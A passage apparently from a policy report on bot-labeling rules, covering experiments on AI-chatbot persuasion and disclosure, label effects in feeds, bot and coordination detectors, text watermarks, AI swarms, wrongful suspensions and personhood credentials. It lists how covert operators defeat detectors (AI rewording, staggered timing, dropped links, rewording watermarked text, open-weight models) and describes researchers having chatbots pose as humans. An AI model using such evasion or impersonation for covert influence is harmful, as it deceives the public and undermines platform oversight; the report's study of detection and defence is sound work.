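Readers can also learn about a speaker's slant from a third party. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that the model's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party. It reduced the change in people's beliefs by 28 percent (confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). As with the intent disclosure, people became more argumentative, but most of the persuasive effect remained.

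A newspaper or platform could give such a warning without the operator's consent, which is an advantage over any rule that depends on compliance. But the chatbot in this experiment argued for the view most economists hold, so the warning left people less well informed. An influence operation could use the same kind of warning to discredit an honest source.

### Readers who think they are talking to a person

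Two experiments come closer to testing a covert bot because they told some people, or hinted, that the chatbot was human. In both, the chatbot tried to talk people out of a dubious belief, whereas influence operations often try to talk people into one.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Both groups debated with GPT-4o for two rounds. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about 10 points out of 100, and belief in other unfounded claims fell by about 5. Neither the description of the partner nor a more human-sounding style made a significant difference to either result.

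But the deception was weak. "Expert" only implies a person, and in their comments at the end, just 45 percent of that group clearly described their partner as human. Another 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little for the researchers to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a much more elaborate deception. Its 554 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and described a related conspiracy theory that they believed. A control group chatted about the fire department. The others debated their theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which half of them believed to be a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers gave these characters backstories, delayed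 their replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

People who knew they were debating an AI became 7 points less confident in their theory, compared with 13 points for those who thought they were debating a person. The gap was 5.88 points (confidence interval 2.58 to 9.17). The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to feel less defensive with a machine. But participants thought the supposed human was more neutral, which seems to account for much of the difference.

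This is the best evidence that an honest bot label could hurt a covert operation. If the same held for political conversations, disclosure would reduce a bot's effect by almost half, about as much as disclosing intent reduced the chatbot's effect in the British experiment. Ballot and colleagues note that their result gives malicious actors a further incentive to hide the origin of AI-written messages.

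The result may be overstated because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. The roughly 180 people left in the human-label group may therefore include the most trusting participants. If the 87 had moved only as far as those who knew they were talking to an AI, the gap would have been about 4 points rather than 6. That is still substantial, but it is uncertain how much of it would carry over to other subjects. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the earlier study's because people are warier of AI on health questions, or because distrust of chatbots in general is growing.

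### Labels in a feed

*Use of bot and content flags to limit the spread of misinformation*, a study of 299 people in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic, examined how people responded to tweets flagged as coming from a bot and containing misinformation. The flags made people think less of the tweets, although the effect was weaker among people who often used social media or followed a lot of news. The bot label may have contributed little to the effect, because a misinformation flag is much more informative. The sample was small, and the study predates ChatGPT.

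Later experiments on feeds mostly label the content rather than the account, and their results differ on whether such labels affect belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made people think a text was less accurate and take less interest in the policy it described, but did not significantly change their support for the policy. In two experiments with political images, *It Works When It Works* found that labels persuaded people that AI had helped make an image, whether or not it had, but did not affect whether they thought the content was true or said they would engage with it. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that in earlier research, too, labels stating only that AI made something did little to discourage engagement, while labels warning that it could mislead did more. This fits the natural experiment on Twitter, in which disclosure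 reduced the comments bots received but not their likes or retweets.

### What labels do to unlabeled posts

The Assembly committee staff who analyzed AB 410 expected labels on honest bots to make people more vigilant. People may instead take a missing label as a sign that a post is genuine, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. An operator that ignores a labeling rule would then benefit from others' compliance.

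*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested both possibilities. In April 2025 its researchers showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 social media posts and asked whether the claim in each was true. Half the claims were false, and half the images were AI-generated. Some people saw no labels, some saw a label on every AI image, and some saw labels that were wrong a third of the time.

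People who saw labels treated them as a sign that the claim was false, instead of becoming more vigilant about all the posts. This helped slightly with false claims illustrated by AI images, which people judged correctly 84.9 percent of the time with a label and 82.1 percent without one. But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made photographs, and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. The paper warns that adversaries might deliberately avoid labels to look more credible. Even so, about three-quarters of those who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms.

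*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total. When only some of the AI-generated images in a set of political posts carried labels, people thought the unlabeled content was more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts that made true claims.

*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, gives the clearest estimate of how much labeling some images makes unlabeled ones seem more authentic. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". On a scale from 0 to 1, the "AI-generated" label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.091 and the "Misleading" label lowered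 it by 0.093. Unlabeled images gained 0.019, about a fifth as much. The gain was clear for genuine photographs (0.024), but for unlabeled AI images it was 0.011 and not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to settle whether labeling some AI images makes the unlabeled ones more believable.

*It Works When It Works* found almost no overall change in how people saw unlabeled AI images, and suggests that two effects canceled out. Seeing labels made people assume an unlabeled image was genuine, but it also made them more skeptical in general. The committee's staff may therefore have been right that labels make people more wary, but wrong to expect this to protect them better. All four of these studies used images, so it is uncertain whether a label on one bot makes a nearby unlabeled account look more human.

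### What partial compliance would change

The experiments with written arguments and chatbots mostly compare people who saw an AI label with people who didn't. Under a real law, some of a campaign's accounts might comply and others might not. Suppose that a campaign's accounts each hold conversations like those in the British experiment, and that 5 percent of the accounts give the intent disclosure. The average shift in attitude would be

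0.95 × 12.6 + 0.05 × 6.3 ≈ 12.3 points,

compared with 12.6 points if no account complied. The campaign would lose about 2.5 percent of its effect. A fifth of the accounts would have to comply to cost it a tenth, and even if half did, it would keep three-quarters.

The type of label hardly matters when few accounts carry it. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, people who thought they were talking to a person moved by about 13 points, and those who knew they were talking to an AI moved by about 7. If 5 percent of a covert operation's accounts disclosed that they were bots, the average shift would fall by about 0.3 points, the same drop as with the intent disclosure.

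The calculation assumes that the disclosures are truthful, that each person talks to only one account, and that every account reaches the same number of people. But an operator that had to label some accounts would choose the ones with the fewest readers. If the labeled 5 percent of accounts held only 1 percent of the conversations, the loss would be 0.06 points.

The starting figure of 12.6 is probably too high for a real campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose proposals on which an AI had already proved persuasive, and participants had to stay for at least two rounds. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, a chatbot that hid its persuasion moved attitudes by only about 1 point. If disclosure also halved a smaller effect like this, the percentage lost would be the same.

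The assumption most likely to fail is that labeling one account does not affect the others. An account that published its real instructions would give investigators a lead to the rest of the network, and the operator could then lose far more than 0.3 points. But labels could also make the remaining 95 percent look more trustworthy.

The German figures allow a rough estimate of the second possibility. On a scale from 0 to 1, labeled posts lost 0.091 in perceived authenticity and unlabeled posts gained 0.019. The two effects would therefore cancel out when about 17 percent of an operation's posts carry labels, or about 11 percent if the smaller gain for AI images alone is the right figure. At 5 percent compliance, the operation's posts would on average look more authentic than they would without the rule, but only by about 0.01, and that gain would disappear if unlabeled fakes don't benefit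 at all. The operator could get the gain without labeling anything, because labels on other people's harmless bots could have the same effect.

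## Finding automation that nobody has labeled

A covert operator leaves its accounts unlabeled, so a labeling rule affects the operator only if someone else finds them. Investigators can study accounts individually, compare them with one another, trace servers and payments, act on tips from other companies, or look for marks that AI providers put in generated text. Each method misses some operations, and most also flag innocent people.

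### Judging one account at a time

Botometer, a free tool from Indiana University, was for years the most widely used bot detector. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) describes how it worked. A user entered the name of a Twitter account, and Botometer collected the account's recent posts and contacts. From these it calculated about a thousand features, such as posting times and the sentiment of the text. A program trained on known bots and known people turned the features into a score between 0 and 1. Botometer had no official cutoff, but researchers usually read scores near 0 as human and scores near 1 as automated.

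Botometer depended on data from Twitter. When the company restricted access in 2023, public checks fell from about 520 a day in June to none by early July. The tool returned in September 2024, but mainly as an archive of past scores, which has none for accounts created since then. It can calculate a new score only if the user supplies the data, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*.

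Botometer also made mistakes when it had all the data it needed. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran it for three months on 4,134 accounts, already knowing which were bots and which were people. The scores were imprecise, especially for accounts that didn't post in English.

AI-written posts have made bots harder to detect. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) examined 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency websites. The researchers could identify the accounts because the operator had carelessly let some of them post the model's refusals, with phrases like "as an AI language model". Botometer, a bot-detection tool trained before ChatGPT came out, flagged almost none of them.

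Yang and Menczer then tried a tool that OpenAI had built to recognize AI-written text, averaging its scores over each account's posts. This worked fairly well on a test set that was half bots and half people. But when they applied the same cutoff to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 (41 percent). They inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Some people scored highly because they posted little more than "thank you" or "amen".

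Newer detectors do much better. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) used language models to imitate Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, and trained detectors on the real and imitated messages. The paper measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best detector reached 0.97 on single messages of the kind it was trained on, but none did better than about 0.72 on single messages from Yang and Menczer's botnet. Averaging the scores for each account in that botnet raised the best result to 0.99, and 20 messages per account were enough for about 0.97. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) also pools scores across an account's posts.

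Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that these figures may overstate how well their detectors work, because the botnet dates from 2023 and its accounts had revealed that they were bots. Their detectors were also worse at recognizing text from the larger of the two models used for imitation, so text from today's leading models may be even harder to recognize. An AI-text detector also can't distinguish a bot from a person who asks ChatGPT to tidy up their posts.

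Another approach ignores the text of posts and uses facts about the account that an operator can't easily rewrite, such as its age, its follower count and how complete its profile is. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) tested these features on 2,432 Twitter accounts and got an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for features of the text. When Katyal made the bots' posts look more like people's, the text detector performed worse, but the history detector's performance didn't change.

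The test was easier than real life, though. Of the human accounts in the sample, 46 percent were verified, while Elmas puts the rate among Twitter's active accounts at about a third of 1 percent. Katyal's detector may therefore have learned partly to tell well-known people from spammers. Katyal acknowledges that operators can defeat it with stolen accounts or accounts they have kept for years. The detector would probably have caught the amplifiers that Alethea found on X, which were all a few days old, but perhaps not the 575,000 dormant accounts stockpiled on Meta's platforms.

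Ordinary users find some bots too. In an experiment described in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), participants could report any of 305 accounts, 80 of them bots. They reported 77 accounts, and 42 of those were bots. Nobody reported the other 38 bots.

### The base-rate problem

An AUC of 0.99 sounds good enough to act on, but covert bots are rare, and even a small error rate among millions of people produces a great many mistakes. The short example near the start used a tiny platform on which every harmless bot carried a label. Suppose instead that a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 are covert bots, 2 million are permitted bots and the remaining 97.9 million belong to people. Its detector flags 95 percent of bots of either kind and wrongly flags 1 percent of people. The share of flagged accounts that are covert bots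 is

(0.95 × 100,000) / (0.95 × 100,000 + 0.95 × 2,000,000 + 0.01 × 97,900,000) ≈ 3.2 percent.

Now suppose that the platform lets permitted bots register, and skips those that do.

| Situation | Covert bots flagged | Permitted bots flagged | People flagged | Covert share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bots register | 95,000 | 1,900,000 | 979,000 | 3.2% |
| 90% of permitted bots register | 95,000 | 190,000 | 979,000 | 7.5% |
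| All permitted bots register | 95,000 | 0 | 979,000 | 8.8% |
| No bots register, detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of people | 95,000 | 1,900,000 | 97,900 | 4.5% |
| 90% register, detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of people | 95,000 | 190,000 | 97,900 | 24.8% |

Registering 90 percent of permitted bots leaves the platform with 1.7 million fewer flags to review. At five minutes per flag, that saves about 71 years of full-time work. As in the smaller example, registration helps much more when the detector rarely flags people, raising the covert share from 4.5 to almost 25 percent.

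But even if every permitted bot complies, the share can't rise above 8.8 percent with the original detector, because registration doesn't reduce the number of people the detector mistakes for bots. The platform also has to check who registers. If it never looks at registered accounts again, an operator that doesn't mind the label can register to avoid investigation.

The detector treats an influence operation's hand-run accounts like ordinary people's accounts. It would flag about three of the invented government office's 300 accounts, mistaking them for automated ones.

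### Comparing accounts

Looking for coordination can find accounts run by people, because 300 people who work for the same office may behave alike even if none of them uses software. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that independent people usually differ in what they share and when, so investigators link accounts that have unusually many actions in common, such as posting the same links, and then look for tightly connected groups. But *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that not all coordination comes from manipulation.

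Researchers seldom know which accounts on a real platform are coordinated, so they can't easily tell how much a detector misses. To address this, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, added invented campaigns to real data from up to 195 public Telegram channels that covered conflicts in the Middle East. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels, which published ten ordinary AI-written posts a day and up to four that pushed the campaign's story. The researchers tested several detectors against operators who took simple precautions.

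| What the detector looks for | AUC against a careless campaign | The operator's precaution | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | Have AI reword every post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 | Spread posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| The same link | 1.00 | Leave out the link | No better than chance |
| Similar meaning, in any wording | 1.00 | Post the story once a day, in vague terms | 0.87–0.94 |

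The detector that compared meaning did best. It found campaigns that reworded every post and even campaigns that wrote half their posts in Russian and half in English. The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because some of the channels that covert campaigns have to hide among naturally resemble one another. When a campaign posted its story only once a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one of the campaign's channels.

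When the detector caught 80 percent of the quietest campaign's channels, it also wrongly flagged about 17 percent of the real ones. It wrongly flagged almost a third of the real channels in some political groups and none in another, mostly because some groups repeat the same sources. The groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a platform that used such a detector to remove accounts could unintentionally favor one side.

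The office in the port campaign would be hard to catch this way if each account mentioned the port once a day or less. Its 300 accounts would give a detector more pairs to compare than 20 would, but the experiment didn't test a campaign of that size.

### Servers, payments and tips

The websites promoted by the botnet that Yang and Menczer studied were easier to connect to one another than its posts were. All three domains were registered on February 8 and 9, 2023, and led to the same IP address. The FBI's investigation of Meliorator also relied on domains, and Meta's investigators use technical traces to connect accounts that look unrelated. Such traces don't depend on whether a person or a bot wrote a post, so they can expose both.

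Payments can help in the same way, because a seller of advertisements or domains may keep a record of the sale. An operation that spends nothing on advertising leaves less to find, and a careful operator can pay through different people and keep its devices separate. Shared infrastructure is weak evidence by itself, because a hosting company may put many unrelated websites at one IP address and everyone in an office may use one internet connection.

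A tip from another company helps mainly by narrowing the search. Suppose a platform receives a list of 100 accounts, half of which are covert bots. The detector from the earlier example would flag 47 or 48 of the bots and probably no more than one person, so about 99 percent of its flags would be right. A larger share of the same detector's flags are right here because covert bots are much more common on the list than across the platform.

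Companies can share tips without a labeling law, as when OpenAI used Anthropic's published findings. But tips cover only networks that someone has already found, and the company that receives a tip may not act on it. X, for example, left up most of the accounts that Meta had named. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", in which universities, civil society groups and international bodies would standardize evidence and publish verified reports that regulators could use.

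### Marks in AI output

The EU's requirement that providers mark AI-generated output could help platforms find covert bots, but marking short posts is difficult. In a well-known design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses the preceding word to divide the model's vocabulary into favored and unfavored words, then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose a favored one. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who knows the rule can check for the mark by counting the favored words.

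Suppose that the two parts are equal in size and that 70 percent of the words in marked text are favored. A marked 40-word post would then have 28 favored words. A person who doesn't know the rule would use 20 on average, but would reach 28 or more by luck in about one post in 120. On a platform with millions of posts a day, that would produce thousands of false alarms a day. In a 200-word text, 70 percent is 140 favored words, which a person would reach by luck less than once in ten million texts. A platform could therefore do better by counting across all of an account's posts, much as Trokhymovych and colleagues did with their scores. They note that almost all methods of detecting AI text, including watermarks, do poorly on short messages.

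Even a perfect watermark would show only that a marked model wrote the text. An operator could have another model reword the text, or use an open-weight model that adds no mark.

### Proposals against AI swarms

All these methods are harder to use against the malicious AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe. Most coordination detectors look for the repeated behavior of traditional botnets, but each account in a swarm can vary its behavior as a person would.

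*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from botnets and from sets of personas that people still largely direct. It concludes that the components of swarms are emerging but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. People were still in charge of most of the operations in Meta's and OpenAI's reports.

Schroeder and colleagues aim to make attacks more expensive and discovery more likely, though they don't expect any defense to be foolproof. They want platforms to look continuously for statistically unusual coordination and to let outsiders audit the results. Users could turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts from accounts that look like part of a swarm. This kind of bot label wouldn't require the operators' cooperation, but they could try to manipulate the shield with false reports.

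They also propose testing detectors against simulated swarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis show why this is difficult. They added campaigns to real data and also built a simulation in which AI agents played 100 real Telegram channels. Every detector failed in the simulation. The agents' ordinary posts were about 40 times more alike than those of the real channels, so the whole simulated platform looked coordinated and the campaign did not stand out. The same could happen on real platforms if people let similar models write more of their posts. The simulated campaigns also influenced some ordinary channels, which repeated the campaigns' claims and so became more likely to look like campaign members.

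Schroeder and colleagues also propose reducing the rewards of manipulation. Platforms could stop paying for engagement that comes from swarms, give it less weight when ranking posts, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. Governments could enforce these measures by having advertising markets or app stores drop platforms that refuse.

### Wrongful removals

In the example with 100 million accounts, the detector flags about ten people for every covert bot. Xiong and colleagues describe an imbalance in which an attacker can produce another version of a message with little effort, while a platform has to verify what it removes and loses its users' trust when it makes a mistake.

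Meta made several such mistakes before elections in the autumn of 2026. On October 17 it suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, which was holding demonstrations across the United States that day to encourage early voting. According to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026), the account disappeared for about 90 minutes at the height of the events, and its administrators couldn't access it for several hours.

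Meta first attributed its suspension of the No Kings Instagram account to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later it apologized and said that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags through the account at about four times the normal rate. Meta's spokesman said this "resembled automated bot traffic" (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension*, 2026).

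A labeling rule would have helped little, because people ran the account and used the software to read rather than post. As more people let AI tools browse for them, reading speed will become a less reliable sign that an account is a covert bot.

On October 27, a week before the midterm elections, Instagram suspended a page that Angie Nixon, the Democratic Senate candidate in Florida, was using to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time. The notice cited rules on "account integrity" and gave her until April 2027 to appeal, according to *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026). The page was back an hour later. Meta had given no public explanation by October 29, according to *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page* (McMorris, 2026), but Wallace writes that Meta later attributed this suspension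 too to its automated systems.

In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts in favor of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied this and blamed technical errors, and Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Wallace does not suggest that a bot detector caused the restrictions, but the case shows that a court can demand equal treatment from a platform. Brazil's electoral court did so under threat of a daily fine of 500,000 reais, or about $98,000. Among other things, Meta promised that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

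Meta can do that for a few campaigns but not for every account it flags. By June 2026 language models had replaced people for about half of its review requests. Meta says the models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers, and if so, the change should help most users. But that figure is an average, and the errors could still fall on political pages in the last days of a campaign, when an hour offline matters more than usual. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detector for automatic bans and that a person should review any punishment.

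A mistaken suspension also hurts a legitimate campaign more than a correct one hurts a covert operator. A campaign that loses its only page for an hour can't reach its supporters, while an operator that loses 30 of 300 fake accounts can keep using the rest.

### Personhood credentials

A wrongly flagged person needs a quick way to show that they aren't a bot. The liveness checks on X and Reddit offer one, but an influence operation's employee can pass them repeatedly for different accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a credential designed to prevent this. The team included DiResta and researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities.

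The system involves a user, an issuer and an online service, as *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later design study, explains. It could work as follows:

1. **Issue.** The issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It might look at a passport or scan the person's iris. It then signs a digital credential, which the person keeps on their phone.
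2. **Proof.** When a platform asks for evidence, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the phone holds a credential from an accepted issuer. The platform doesn't learn whose it is.
3. **Limit per person.** The phone also combines a secret number in the credential with the platform's name to make a code. The same person always produces the same code on X, so X can count how many accounts share it. The person's code on Reddit is different, so the two companies can't use the codes to match accounts.

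If X allowed three accounts per code, the government office would need credentials from 100 people to verify its 300 accounts. The limit would constrain small networks less. The eleven smaller networks in Meta's August 2026 report averaged about 41 accounts, which 14 people could verify.

A credential limits how many accounts one person can have, but unlike a bot label, it doesn't show whether a person or software is writing. A real person can verify an account and then let software run it, and *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out that people and bots form a spectrum.

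The most practical objection is that operators could rent identities. If 100 people each lent the office a credential for $50, the office would pay $5,000, less than the fake think tank called the Burke Institute spent on advertising. Renting would become riskier over time, though. A platform that bans a code bans the person behind it, so anyone who rents out a credential could lose their own access. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest verifying people again periodically. This would raise the price, but probably not enough to stop a government, which could avoid the cost by issuing credentials to people who don't exist. Platforms would have to decide which issuers to trust, and refusing a country's credentials would shut out its honest citizens too.

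Credentials could also exclude people. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identification. Iris scans would reach some of them but raise privacy problems. Having several issuers and making credentials optional would help. A platform might ask for a credential only when its detector has flagged an account, and offer a human review to anyone without one. That would protect most people, though flagged users without credentials would wait longer.

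In the base-rate example, if 90 percent of permitted bots had registered and 90 percent of the wrongly flagged people cleared themselves with a credential, the covert share of the remaining flags would rise from 7.5 to about 25 percent. This assumes that no covert operator used rented credentials. Credentials can thus reduce the number of people left among the flagged accounts, as registration does for permitted bots.

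The most serious objection to credentials concerns surveillance. A zero-knowledge proof can keep the issuer from learning which sites a person uses, but the issuer still knows who has a credential. If platforms required a credential to post, a government that issued them could silence critics by refusing or revoking theirs. Cryptography can't prevent that, so the system would also need laws that limit revocation, several independent issuers, and platforms that people can use without a credential. Schroeder and colleagues favor "verified-yet-anonymous posting" but warn that credentials are no cure-all, since criminals can hijack verified accounts.

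### Who can check the detectors

Outsiders can't judge how well these detection methods work without data from the platforms. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers had used Twitter's data since 2006 to study misinformation, crises and political behavior. After Elmas and others lost their free access in 2023, much of the work moved to older data or other platforms. Katyal tested on old Twitter accounts, Trokhymovych and colleagues on a botnet from 2023, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis on Telegram, where they collected more than a million messages through the official interface. None of the three measured how well a detector works on X in 2026. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) concludes that nobody can reliably verify detectors for X without current data.

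Researchers can still buy data from X. According to Archivarix's *X API v2 (official)*, a third-party guide, X has charged $0.005 to read a post since early 2026 and no longer has a free tier. Reading 20 posts from each of 100,000 accounts would cost $10,000, which a funded project might afford. Reading the 3.2 billion tweets that Elmas used for comparison would cost $16 million.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give researchers access to data, which *Social Bots* (2023) calls a potential remedy. Access to posts alone would be enough for outsiders to test detectors and check whether errors fall more heavily on one political group. But posts don't include the sign-in records that platforms use to connect accounts, and those records can identify people who have good reasons to be anonymous. Privacy concerns also led Twitter in 2019 to stop sharing whether an account had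 location features turned on, which had been an important clue for detectors.

Schroeder and colleagues propose controlled environments where approved researchers could analyze sensitive data without removing it. They also want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behavior and to let its owner contest the flag. Researchers could then count how often the owners were right to get a first estimate of the error rates that X hasn't published.
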